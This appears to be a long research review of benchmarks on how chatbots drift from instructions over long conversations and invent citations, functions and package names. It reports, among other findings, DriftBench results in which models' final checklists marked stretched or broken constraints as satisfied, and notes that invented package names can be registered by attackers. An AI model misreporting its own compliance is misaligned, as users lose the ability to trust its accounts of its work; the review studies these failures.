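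Real failures cluster in some conversations and leave others untouched. Varshney and Yadav call a conversation successful only if every reply satisfies all the constraints in force and shows no residue. Llama 3.1 8B satisfied 79.3% of constraints overall, and 27.5% of its conversations, which averaged six turns, were successful. With two constraints in force at each turn, independent failures would leave only about 6% of conversations free of omissions (0.793 to the power of 12). The actual success rate is higher because the failures cluster, which matters to a user who wants to know how many sessions will go badly.

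For stronger models in short conversations, the number of constraints seems to matter more than the number of turns. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one to three constraints over four to ten turns. The models kept track of the constraints as the conversation got longer, but each added constraint lowered the share of tasks they passed.

### Fifty turns in five regimes

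SEQUOR, the 50-turn test by Canaverde and colleagues, separates these influences by pairing the same questions with different sets of constraints. The constraints come from a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots in 2023. A language model extracted every instruction about language, style, format or number from the users' messages, and automatic filters removed duplicates, offensive wording and anything not in English. Three model judges then tested each remaining constraint on 100 tasks. A constraint was kept only if every judge found that it made sense for at least 70 of the tasks and that at least 70 replies written without it failed to satisfy it. The judges also had to agree on at least 70 verdicts.

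The requirement about replies written without the constraint excludes rules that models would satisfy by accident. The 1,446 remaining rules include "Don't use any pronouns", "Present facts in bullet point form" and "All responses must be snarky". Few programmers would ask for snarky replies, and the pool has no rules about the content of a reply, so the results apply to technical work only by analogy.

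A language model also wrote 50 questions for each of 200 invented people, based on a day in that person's life. No question depends on an earlier answer, so the tasks aren't designed to get harder as the conversation goes on. The user never comments on a failure. Each of the 200 sets of questions appears in seven versions, which makes 1,400 conversations. The seven versions cover five regimes, because Replace and Add each have a five-turn and a ten-turn form.

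Per-turn accuracy is the share of the 200 conversations in which the reply at a given turn satisfies every constraint in force. A model judge decides whether each reply does so, and it was right about 94% of the time on prepared answers. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from turn 1 to turn 50, using the ten-turn forms of Replace and Add.

| Regime | Constraints | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
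|---|---|---|---|
| Single | one at turn 1 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Tuples | three at turn 1 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Replace | one at a time, with a new one every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| Add | one at turn 1, another at turn 11, a third at turn 21 | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Everything | up to three, added or replaced at random turns | 27.2 | 9.0 |

Canaverde and colleagues write these falls with a percent sign, but they are differences in percentage points. With a single constraint, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points. A model that went from 90% to 64% would have lost 26 points, or 29% of its original accuracy. The average for Add is 63 in their text and 65 in their table. The drops in their abstract are much smaller, at about 11, 40 and 9. Those are not averages but are close to the figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven models.

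A drop in score is hard to interpret without the starting score. GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points with a single constraint, the smallest drop of any model. But only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the largest Qwen3 model stayed above 70% throughout the Everything regime.

Add has the largest fall partly because its conversations start with one constraint and end with three, so the fall reflects both the added constraints and the longer conversation. A fairer comparison begins at turn 21, when Add and Tuples both have three constraints in force. Add still scores lower from then on, even though its later constraints are more recent. This supports Canaverde and colleagues' conclusion that models find constraints harder when they arrive one by one. *SWE-IF* found the opposite for code, where models followed instructions better over several rounds of editing than when all of them came at once. This may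 be because a coding model revises a program that may already satisfy the earlier instructions, whereas a model in SEQUOR has to apply every constraint to a new question.

In Replace, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time the user gave a new constraint, then often declined faster than it had at the start. The total fall from turn 1 to the end was almost as large as in Single, even though the last constraint in Replace, given at turn 41, was only ten turns old by then and the constraint in Single was fifty turns old. The age of an instruction therefore cannot fully explain the decline.

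For some models, part of the fall in accuracy in the Single, Tuples and Add regimes may come from truncation. When a conversation outgrew the context window, which Canaverde and colleagues report happened with some models, they kept only its most recent part, so instructions still in force could be lost. GPT-oss-120B wrote such long replies that its conversations in the Single regime averaged 95,000 tokens, with wide variation, while the smallest context windows in the test held about 128,000. The Everything regime avoids this problem because each constraint in force appeared within the previous 15 turns, but average accuracy there still fell by 27 points.

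Yang also ran three Qwen3 models on the first 30 turns of Tuples. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, started highest, at 73.5%, so a one-turn test would have ranked it first, but it lost 32.5 points and finished below both smaller ones. After training on StateIF's simulated conversations, the same model lost 3 points, so a decline as large as the untrained model's evidently isn't inevitable in long conversations.

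### What the earlier replies do to the last one

In SEQUOR each model writes all its own replies, so its input at turn 30 includes any mistakes it made earlier. Robinette and colleagues measured how much this matters by writing the earlier replies themselves. Their test, VerIFY, has 28 instructions that a program can check, such as ending each reply with the word "mountain". The instruction comes at turn 1, question-and-answer pairs or everyday dialogue fill the middle turns, and only the last turn is scored. Half of the final questions make the instruction awkward to follow, such as asking for the opposite of love after a ban on the word "hate".

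In the three versions of the filler, the earlier replies all follow the instruction, all break it, or are left as they were in the source, where each may do either. These are the results for Llama 3 70B with question-and-answer filler.

| Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the instruction | 83.2% | 82.1% | 77.5% |
| Unaltered | 62.5% | 52.9% | 49.3% |
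| All break the instruction | 58.9% | 31.1% | 16.1% |

Going from 10 to 50 turns lowers the model's compliance by about six points when the earlier replies followed instructions, and by 43 points when they didn't. Some of this difference comes from the model imitating earlier replies. When Robinette and colleagues removed the instruction but kept 49 replies that followed it, Llama 3 70B complied with the style rules in 57.7% of final replies, compared with 3.1% after unaltered filler.

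The four models in this test are old and the conversations short, averaging under 5,000 tokens even at 50 turns, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. The design still identifies the effect of a model's own earlier mistakes, which SEQUOR's curves can't separate from the effect of distance from the instruction. If a model slips at turn 12, that mistake stays in its context, and its later failures may come more from imitating it than from the distance from turn 1. Imitation might also explain the results in Add, where the conversation already contains twenty replies written without the third constraint when that constraint arrives.

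In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026), the user begins each conversation by limiting every answer to five sentences. The assistant's next replies, written in advance by GPT-5, all respect the limit, so the model sees no bad examples before the last message invites a long answer. For comparison, each conversation has a single-message version that contains both the limit and a question inviting a long answer. There were about 100 cases of each kind.

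| Model | Limit and question in one message | Limit at the start of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 24% |

Across all nine models, compliance fell from 76% to 40%. The tempting question can't be the only cause, since most of the models kept to the limit when it was in the same message as the question. Imitating earlier replies should have helped compliance, because those replies were all short.

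Myung argues that length alone isn't the main cause either, citing a peak of 96% at 10 turns, but that figure comes from a different task in the same study, in which the model had to choose the right tool. Compliance with the sentence limit was 40% in the shortest conversations Myung lists and 25% in the longest. At the lengths in between, it ranged from 15% to 38% with no clear pattern. These figures are too uneven to show a steady decline or rule one out. The range of lengths is also narrow. Myung's instructions for generating the conversations count each message as a turn, so 5 to 15 "turns" are only about three to eight exchanges.

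Some of the failures may not be omissions. One of Myung's sample final messages asks for the whole story of Cinderella "in detail". StateIF allows for an implicit override, in which a new request replaces an old rule without mentioning it, and a user who asks for the whole story in detail may well no longer want the five-sentence limit. A scorer who recorded the request as an override would accept a long reply. That reading is less natural when the limit and the question are in the same message, so part of GPT-4o's 33-point drop could reflect a different interpretation of what the user wants. Testers can avoid the ambiguity with a final question that tends to produce a long answer but doesn't ask for one, such as how an aeroplane is built.

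## Telling forgetting from disregard

A score shows that a reply broke an instruction, but not why. The match statement at turn 3 of the ten-turn illustration could have several causes. The application may have dropped turn 1 before sending the text to the model. The model may have received turn 1 but failed to find the Python version in it. Or the model may have written code for a newer version even though it could have named the correct one if asked. Storing more of the conversation would help in the first case but not in the third. *Forgetting* means failing to reproduce an instruction or fact when asked, and *disregard* means giving a reply that departs from something the model can reproduce. Both words describe what the model outputs and imply nothing about intent.

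### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct control is a restatement probe. The tester copies the conversation at the turn in question and asks the copy to list the user's rules word for word. Using a copy keeps the answer out of the original conversation, where it would repeat the rules in the recent text and act as a reminder. The question also should not reveal the answer, so the tester can ask "Which Python version do I run?" but not "Did you remember that I run 3.9?"

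A tester can also add turns without adding pressure, for instance by having the user write only "Continue." If the replies still follow the instructions and stay accurate, the number of turns alone isn't the cause. To test whether distance matters, the tester can move a fact and leave everything else alone, for example by stating the Python version at turn 1, 25 or 48 of a 50-turn conversation. Putting filler between the fact and the request is easier, but it also lengthens the conversation, so the tester can't separate the two effects. The tester can also restate the rule just before the test, or add only a general reminder to respect earlier rules, so that the model still has to find them.

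All of these controls assume that the instruction influences the reply in the first place. Zhu tests that assumption by replacing the instruction with neutral text of the same length, in the same position, and comparing the results:

effect = (share of replies that comply with the instruction present) − (share that comply with the neutral text)

If 60% of replies comply with the instruction in place and 58% comply without it, Zhu's scheme labels the instruction "inert", because compliance is below 80% and the 2-point effect is within 20 points of zero. The same effect with 95% compliance would make the instruction "redundant", since the model does what the user wants anyway. Deleting the instruction is not an adequate substitute for Zhu's method, because the two methods agreed no better than chance on ten constraints.

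| What the controls show | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| The probe fails, and the rule is missing from the model's input | the application dropped the text |
| The probe fails, though the rule is in the input | forgetting |
| The probe succeeds, and a general reminder restores compliance | the model can find and follow the rule but doesn't apply it unprompted |
| The probe succeeds, and replies fail only when the user asks for changes | the new requests compete with the rule |
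| Replies fail just as often when everything is in one message | the task or the rule is difficult, with or without a conversation |
| Neutral text in place of the rule makes no difference | the rule has no influence on the reply |

### Research plans under pressure

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, combined several of these controls in a test called DriftBench. The task is to plan a piece of research. Each of 38 briefs, from 24 fields, gives an objective, five to eight hard constraints and three to five "banned moves". One brief asks whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks in US counties, and one of its constraints excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Seven models wrote proposals in four conditions:

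- Single-shot: one message asks for the final proposal.
- Neutral: the conversation has six turns, and the user writes "Continue." at turns 2 to 5.
- Pressure: over the same six turns, the user asks for more novelty, a clearer mechanism, one more component and a tighter causal story.
- Checkpointed: the pressure is the same, but extra prompts after turns 2 and 4 take the model back to the brief.

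Each model worked on each brief twice in each condition. Of the 2,128 planned runs, 12 failed and 2,116 were scored. In every condition, the system message includes an instruction to refuse any refinement that would break a hard constraint. A request for one more component therefore doesn't override the brief, which removes much of the ambiguity in Myung's request for the whole story of Cinderella.

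A model judge scores the final proposal's adherence from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the proposal fully respects every hard constraint, and a 3 means that it stretches one or handles it ambiguously. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 stand for one, two, and three or more clear violations. A restatement probe follows each of the first five turns, and recall is the share of hard constraints and banned moves that the answer reproduces. From the judge's score and the turn-5 probe, Kruthof calculates a "knows but violates" (KBV) rate:

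KBV = (pressure runs with recall ≥ 0.8 and adherence < 4) ÷ (all pressure runs)

The table also gives the same calculation for the neutral and checkpointed runs.

| Model | Neutral (Opus 4.6 as judge) | Pressure (Opus 4.6) | Checkpointed (Opus 4.6) | Pressure (GPT-5.4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 7.9% | 4.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.6% | 15.8% | 8.0% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 80.3% |
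| Qwen3-235B | 24.0% | 55.4% | 36.0% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no score | 75.0% | no score | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6% | 76.3% | 72.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 96.1% |

The two judges give very different levels because most pressure runs score 3 or 4, so a slightly stricter judge moves many of them across the cutoff. Under both judges, pressure lowers adherence and GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate.

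Forgetting can't explain these failures. Every turn-5 answer that wasn't cut short passed the 0.8 threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro at first seemed to be an exception, but a limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off most of its answers. When Kruthof ran the probes again with a higher limit, all of them passed, and the model's KBV rate under pressure rose from 18.4% to 25.0%. (Its neutral rate still uses the shortened answers and may be slightly low.)

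High recall is unsurprising, though, because the brief stayed in the model's input and no conversation filled more than 6.3% of a context window. The probe tests whether the model can find and copy the constraints when its proposal departs from them, rather than whether it remembers them. "Knows" therefore overstates what the probe measures, and the result may not hold in a session long enough for the model to have trouble finding the brief.

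"Violates" is also too strong for most cases. With Opus 4.6 as judge, 91.1% of the runs that count towards KBV scored 3, which means a constraint was stretched but not clearly violated. The failure rate is much lower when counted by constraint than by run. Under pressure, Llama-3.3-70B left 15.2% of hard constraints unsatisfied, up from 3.9% in a single message, though 93.4% of its pressure runs count as failures.

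Human raters, who didn't know the model or the condition, confirmed that some constraints were plainly broken. They found at least one violation in 7.7% of single-shot runs (2 of 26), 21.4% of neutral runs (3 of 14), 36.6% of pressure runs (15 of 41) and 35.7% of checkpointed runs (10 of 28). These groups are small, but the judges' ratings also showed an increase from single-shot to pressure runs.

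The KBV rate doesn't measure how much of the failure the conversation caused. GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet, and Opus 4.6 judged the other models. They scored 33.2% of single-shot proposals below 4, compared with 31.3% with neutral turns and 53.2% under pressure. On average, the extra turns alone did no harm, and the user's requests raised the share by about 20 percentage points.

One of Flash-Lite's runs on the measles brief shows why the baseline matters. At turn 1, before any pressure, the proposal excluded counties with fewer than 1,000 residents instead of 10,000. Every later checklist repeated the wrong number and marked the constraint as satisfied. The model gave the correct number when probed at turn 5, so the run counts towards KBV, but pressure can't have caused a mistake made before it was applied. A better explanation is copying from earlier replies, the effect Robinette and colleagues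 measured. When probed after turns 2 and 4, the model also gave the wrong number. Those answers would still have passed, with eight of nine items right, a recall of 0.89. A stricter formula would require the model to restate the particular constraint its proposal broke. This would change little in DriftBench, since nearly all the complete turn-5 answers were exact.

The false tick in the checklist was typical. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a judge found that a commercial model's proposal had stretched or broken a constraint. The model's final checklist included the constraint in 229 of them and never flagged a problem. Asking a chatbot whether it followed the rules therefore doesn't replace checking the reply.

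If the models had merely lost track of the brief, the checkpoints should have fixed the proposals. The checkpoints helped Qwen3-235B but made almost no difference to Llama-3.3-70B or Flash-Lite. Sonnet's rate, with GPT-5.4 as judge, fell from 98.7% to 86.8%. A limit on reply length cut off many of Sonnet's proposals, and among the complete ones the rate fell more, from 26 of 26 to 11 of 20.

It is still unclear why the models depart from constraints they can restate. They may give too much weight to the latest message, or favour proposals that look impressive. Kruthof argues against the first explanation, saying that models which simply complied with the latest message would all fail equally. That doesn't follow, because models can differ in how much weight they give the latest message.

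There is less evidence for technical work. A pilot tested three models on ten coding briefs, with 120 runs in total. Flash-Lite's KBV rate under pressure was 80%, close to its 76.3% on research plans, but 19 of its 20 single-shot replies also scored below 4, so pressure wasn't responsible. Gemini 3.1 Pro's KBV rate was 25% and GPT-5.4-mini's was 10%, each based on 20 pressure runs. No coding reply contained a clear violation, and Kruthof doesn't claim that the finding extends to code.

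### Facts the user mentions once

DriftBench puts the constraints in a labelled list, but users also mention important facts in passing, like the nut allergy in MultiChallenge. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, an early test of how models handle such remarks. It starts from 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. Each preference comes in three forms, one stated outright and two that the model has to infer, which makes 3,000 pairs. A user might say that they dislike jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. An ordinary answer would probably go against the preference, so a model can't easily pass by luck. Zhao and colleagues inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the two messages.

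For most of the models, accuracy fell below 10% after only ten turns. The next table shows the results for stated restaurant preferences when the final question included a reminder to consider the user's earlier preference but didn't repeat that preference.

| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
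| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |

These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the comparison helps separate failing to apply a preference from failing to find it. After ten turns, GPT-4o could find and follow nearly every preference once reminded, so almost all its failures without the reminder came from not applying preferences it could find. After 300 turns, the same reminder raised accuracy only to 23%, which suggests that the model could no longer find most of the preferences. O1-preview still reached 98%. For most models, the best method was to search the conversation for the exchanges most similar to the question and add them to the prompt, which also suggests that the models had trouble finding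 the preference.

Zhao and colleagues called a failure an "unaware" violation if the reply broke a preference without mentioning it, and an "inconsistency" violation if the reply acknowledged the preference and then contradicted it. Most failures without a reminder were unaware violations. The label is too strong, however, since a model may not mention a preference and still be able to restate it. Otherwise, GPT-4o could not have jumped from 7% to 98%. Reminders also led some replies to cite preferences the user had never expressed.

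Stating more preferences made Claude 3 Sonnet more likely to follow the first one, even when the others were unrelated. Adding constraints usually has the opposite effect. But the final question tested only the first preference, so the model didn't have to satisfy them all at once, and each new preference may have served as another reminder.

*Hy-MultiTurn*, which researchers at Tencent and Peking University published in July 2026, tests newer models in longer conversations. It has 209 tasks in Chinese, each 12 to 76 turns long, in six categories based on failures of a real chatbot. The best of 22 model configurations, GPT-5.5, earned 77.2% of the available credit, weighted by importance, but only 41.1% of its replies met every requirement. The researchers chose the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so, as with MultiChallenge, the scores don't measure how often models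 fail in ordinary use.

One category tests whether chatbots take account of facts mentioned in passing. At turn 2 of one task, the user complains about cat hair on the couch. After about forty turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A reply that recommends any flower toxic to cats scores zero. GPT-5.5 scored 71.2% in this category, Claude Opus 4.7 52.2%, Grok 4.5 48.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 19.2%.

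In a pet-safety task, Grok 4.5 took account of the cat and recognised the danger of lilies, but recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. It had applied the fact incompletely rather than forgetting it or disregarding it altogether, and a restatement probe would have missed the problem. Similarly, when writing code, a model may avoid match statements because the user runs Python 3.9 but use another feature that the version lacks.

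*Hy-MultiTurn* also varied the conversation history to find out where errors begin. Each of 17 models answered the final message with its own earlier replies in the history, with replies written by GPT-5.5 instead, and with only the user's messages.

| Task | Own earlier replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a fact mentioned in passing | 44.3% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
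| Use the latest of several revised values | 61.3% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Withhold an action until a condition holds | 56.5% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

GPT-5.5's replies helped with facts mentioned in passing because they often turned a remark into an explicit condition, such as a need for pet-safe plants, which in effect served as a reminder. With revised values, such as a price that changes four times, removing the earlier replies helped as much as replacing them. Evidently, the models' own summaries had preserved old values that interfered with the new ones. These results are averages from one run with one judge, and models differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on facts mentioned in passing, for example, fell from 78.6% to 66.3% with GPT-5.5's replies.

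The history made little difference to the third kind of task. In one example, the user lists the formal triggers for quarantining a batch of medicine, reports several worrying signs that aren't on the list, and then asks for a table of quarantine actions because a director wants it. The right reply records the facts and leaves out the actions. Since the triggers are explicit and cleaning up the history doesn't help, the failures look more like those in DriftBench than like forgetting.

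### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, question the common assumption that a model moves further from its instructions with every turn. They don't count broken constraints. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and they compare these probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. If q_t is the tested model's distribution at turn t and p_t the reference's, the divergence is

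D_t = Σ q_t(y) × log(q_t(y) / p_t(y))

where the sum runs over the possible tokens y. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions match. If the tested model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% while the reference gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37.

In one experiment, three small or medium-sized open models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to use exactly three bullet points, an academic tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user pressed for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, language models played customers of a shop and an airline, so that experiment measured drift in simulated users. In both, the divergence fluctuated around a level instead of continuing to grow. When Dongre and colleagues reminded the simulated customers of their goals at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and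 a model judge's ratings rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

To estimate the level, they fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t

The change is zero at D = −a/b. They interpret a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it has strayed. But a series that varies at random around a fixed average also gives a b of about −1, since an ordinary value tends to follow an unusually high one. Without reminders, the fitted values were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two are what noise alone would produce, so they are consistent with a steady level but are not evidence of a force that maintains it.

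The fits with reminders are harder to reconcile with the theory. Llama 3.1 8B's level fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but its b of −2.44 implies swings that grow by 44% each turn instead of settling down. Llama 3.1 70B's level rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift.

DriftBench supports part of this picture. When Opus 4.6 scored Flash-Lite's proposals turn by turn, average adherence fell by 0.39 points at turn 2, when the first request for novelty came, and by only another 0.05 by turn 5. The share of proposals scoring below 4 rose from 42.1% to 78.9% at turn 2 and reached 86.8% at turn 5. There was no such drop with neutral turns, and GPT-5.4's adherence barely changed even under pressure. Adherence did level off, but that helps users little because most proposals still fell short.

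The two studies differ on complexity and reminders. In DriftBench, the judge also scored from 0 to 4 how far each proposal had grown beyond what the brief needed. Averaged over GPT-5.4 and Flash-Lite, that score rose by 1.13 points at turn 2 and by another 0.51 by turn 5, with no sign of stopping. Going back over the brief, which should have lowered the level of drift, left Llama-3.3-70B's failure rate almost unchanged.

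The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A model will have a high divergence if it follows every constraint but words its answers differently from GPT-4.1, and a low one if it breaks the same constraints in the same way GPT-4.1 does. The experiments also ran for only six and eight turns, which is too short to show that a plateau lasts. The decline that Canaverde and colleagues found continued well past that point.

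## Counting invented details

A scorer can find most ignored instructions by reading the conversation alone, but has to check outside evidence, such as the cited paper or the library's documentation, to recognise an invented detail. The scorer also has to decide what to divide the count by, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

### From a reply to a rate

The scorer first splits the reply into claims that are each true or false on their own. For example, "Python 3.10 added the match statement, which PEP 622 proposed" contains two claims. Opinions and admissions of doubt don't count as claims. For each claim, the scorer looks up the cited source, or searches for evidence if none is cited. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number checked.

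Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the whole source. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that SAFE, a widely used automatic checker, reads only the short extracts that a search engine returns. It can therefore reject a true claim because the evidence is in a footnote, or accept a false one because an ambiguous extract seems to confirm it. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrongly adds that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. Checking only the title would miss this error, because the requirement that answers don't change over time is in the paper itself.

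### Checking code

Code rarely cites sources, so the scorer checks the names in it instead. The examples below come from Fan and colleagues.

| What the code names | Invented example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Package | pip install pandas-pro==9.4.1 | look up the name and version in the package registry |
| Import | from numpy import dataframe | install the real package and try the import |
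| Function | pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl") | look for the function in the user's version of the library |
| Argument | json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True) | run the call |

The last example is almost the same as the failure at turn 10 of the ten-turn illustration, and it shows why reading a function's definition may not be enough. The definition of json.loads accepts any extra named argument and passes it to another part of the library, which then rejects it, so a checker that only compared the argument with the definition would miss the error.

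Checking each name separately fails when the conversation defines the function. Suppose turn 2 defines load_orders and turn 6 calls it. A checker that receives only the call and searches the web for load_orders finds nothing and reports an invention. Fan and colleagues avoid many of these errors by giving their model judge the entire reply and asking whether it contains any invention. For load_orders, though, the judge would also need the reply from turn 2. In a long job, the safest check is to run the new code together with all the earlier code.

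### Three turns in four fields

HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, opens each conversation with one of 950 seed questions. Legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines have 250 questions each, and programming in Python, Scala, R and Elixir has 200 in total. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A simulated user reads the replies and asks two follow-up questions, so every conversation has three turns. The user's messages tell the model to cite a source wherever it relies on one.

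In law, research and medicine, a language model extracts the claims that carry a citation. The judge then searches for each source in up to five rounds, reads web pages and PDFs in full, and decides whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the conversations in each field and drew five claims from each reply, for at most 1,500 claims per field. The rate is

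H = (hallucinated claims) ÷ (extracted and verifiable claims)

In coding they used all 200 conversations, or 600 replies, and counted whole replies:

H = (replies with an invented installation, import or function call) ÷ (all replies)

These are the results for some of the models, in percent.

| Model | Coding | Law | Medicine | Research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 85.1 |
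| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 74.6 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 38.2 |

The average combines three rates per claim with one rate per reply, so Opus 4.5's 30.2% is a summary score, not a share of claims or replies. The rates per claim are high partly because the judge is strict. It fails a claim if the source supports only part of it, or if any detail of the citation is wrong, such as the year. A true statement with a faulty citation therefore counts as a hallucination, and 84% does not mean that 84% of the statements were false. The count excludes claims without a citation. All the models came out between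 August and December 2025, and newer versions did better than older ones in the same family, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

Web search greatly reduced citations of sources that don't exist or are misdescribed. On research questions, the share of claims with such citations fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of claims whose source didn't support them fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't open PDFs, the usual format of research papers, and note that Claude cited more encyclopedias while GPT cited more papers. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

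In coding, search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of faulty replies, from 32.2% to 15.8%, but Opus's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. The rise was 20 more faulty replies out of 600, 13 of them in Elixir. Chance alone could produce it, so it is weak evidence that search harmed Opus, but search clearly helped Opus less than it helped GPT-5.2-thinking. A model with a search tool may not look up every function it uses.

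More reasoning had an uneven effect. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 46.4% without reasoning and 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also made more claims, which doesn't count against them in a per-claim rate but may be noticeable to a user.

From turn 1 to turn 3, the rates rose in the three fields that require citations and fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models repeating their own mistakes, since wrong citations from the first turn sometimes reappeared later. This happened to 34 of GPT-5.2's 166 incorrect references (20%) but only 10 of Opus 4.5's 256 (4%), so copying the same citation can't explain most of the later errors. In coding, the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. The simulated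 user was also asked to be specific in the legal conversations, where a narrower question may require a more obscure case. Because the questions changed along with the turn number, neither trend isolates the effect of conversation length.

### Packages that don't exist

Invented package names are the easiest invented details to count, because a program can look up each name in the public registries where programmers get most packages, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. These names are also a security risk, because an attacker can register one so that people who follow the chatbot's suggestion install the attacker's code.

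Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, asked eleven models for code in three languages and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one invented package. They counted a package as invented if it was missing from the registry or first appeared there after the model's training data ended. Rates ranged from 0.22% for Nemotron-Llama-3.1 in JavaScript and Rust to 46.15% for Granite 3.0 in Python. GPT-4o's rates were 1.8% in JavaScript, 3.5% in Python and 11.0% in Rust. Models specialised for code did worse on average than general ones (30.2% against 14.6% in Python). But five of the six specialised models were small, and small models invented more packages, so specialisation may not be the cause.

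*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives the most thorough recent count of invented package names. Churilov gave each of five models the same set of almost 40,000 programming prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had put to 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The results are reported both per package mention and per reply. The last column here is calculated from the refusal rate and the rate per reply, since a refusal names no packages.

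| Model | Refused or gave no usable code | Invented, per package mention | Replies with an invention | Same, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

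GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest rate per reply, and comes third when refusals are left out. Even the last column isn't a perfectly fair comparison, because a model may refuse the prompts on which it would have invented something. The rates per reply are lower than those per mention because many replies name no package. On average, each model named fewer than one package per reply.

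In the 2024 study, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and openly downloadable models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only downloadable model Churilov tested, now invents packages at about the same rate as the other four, but none of the five has a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo. The five don't include any of today's strongest models, so the results don't show how much those have improved.

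Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates that were too high, at 4.62% to 6.10%, because they relied on an outdated list of packages and counted some correct imports as inventions. The package opencv-python, for example, is installed under that name but imported as cv2. The corrections removed 296 of Haiku's 1,394 supposed inventions, including 189 import names like this one. Checking only the current registry can also undercount inventions, because someone may register an invented name after the model's reply. This happened to 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, so Churilov compares each package's creation date with the time of the reply.

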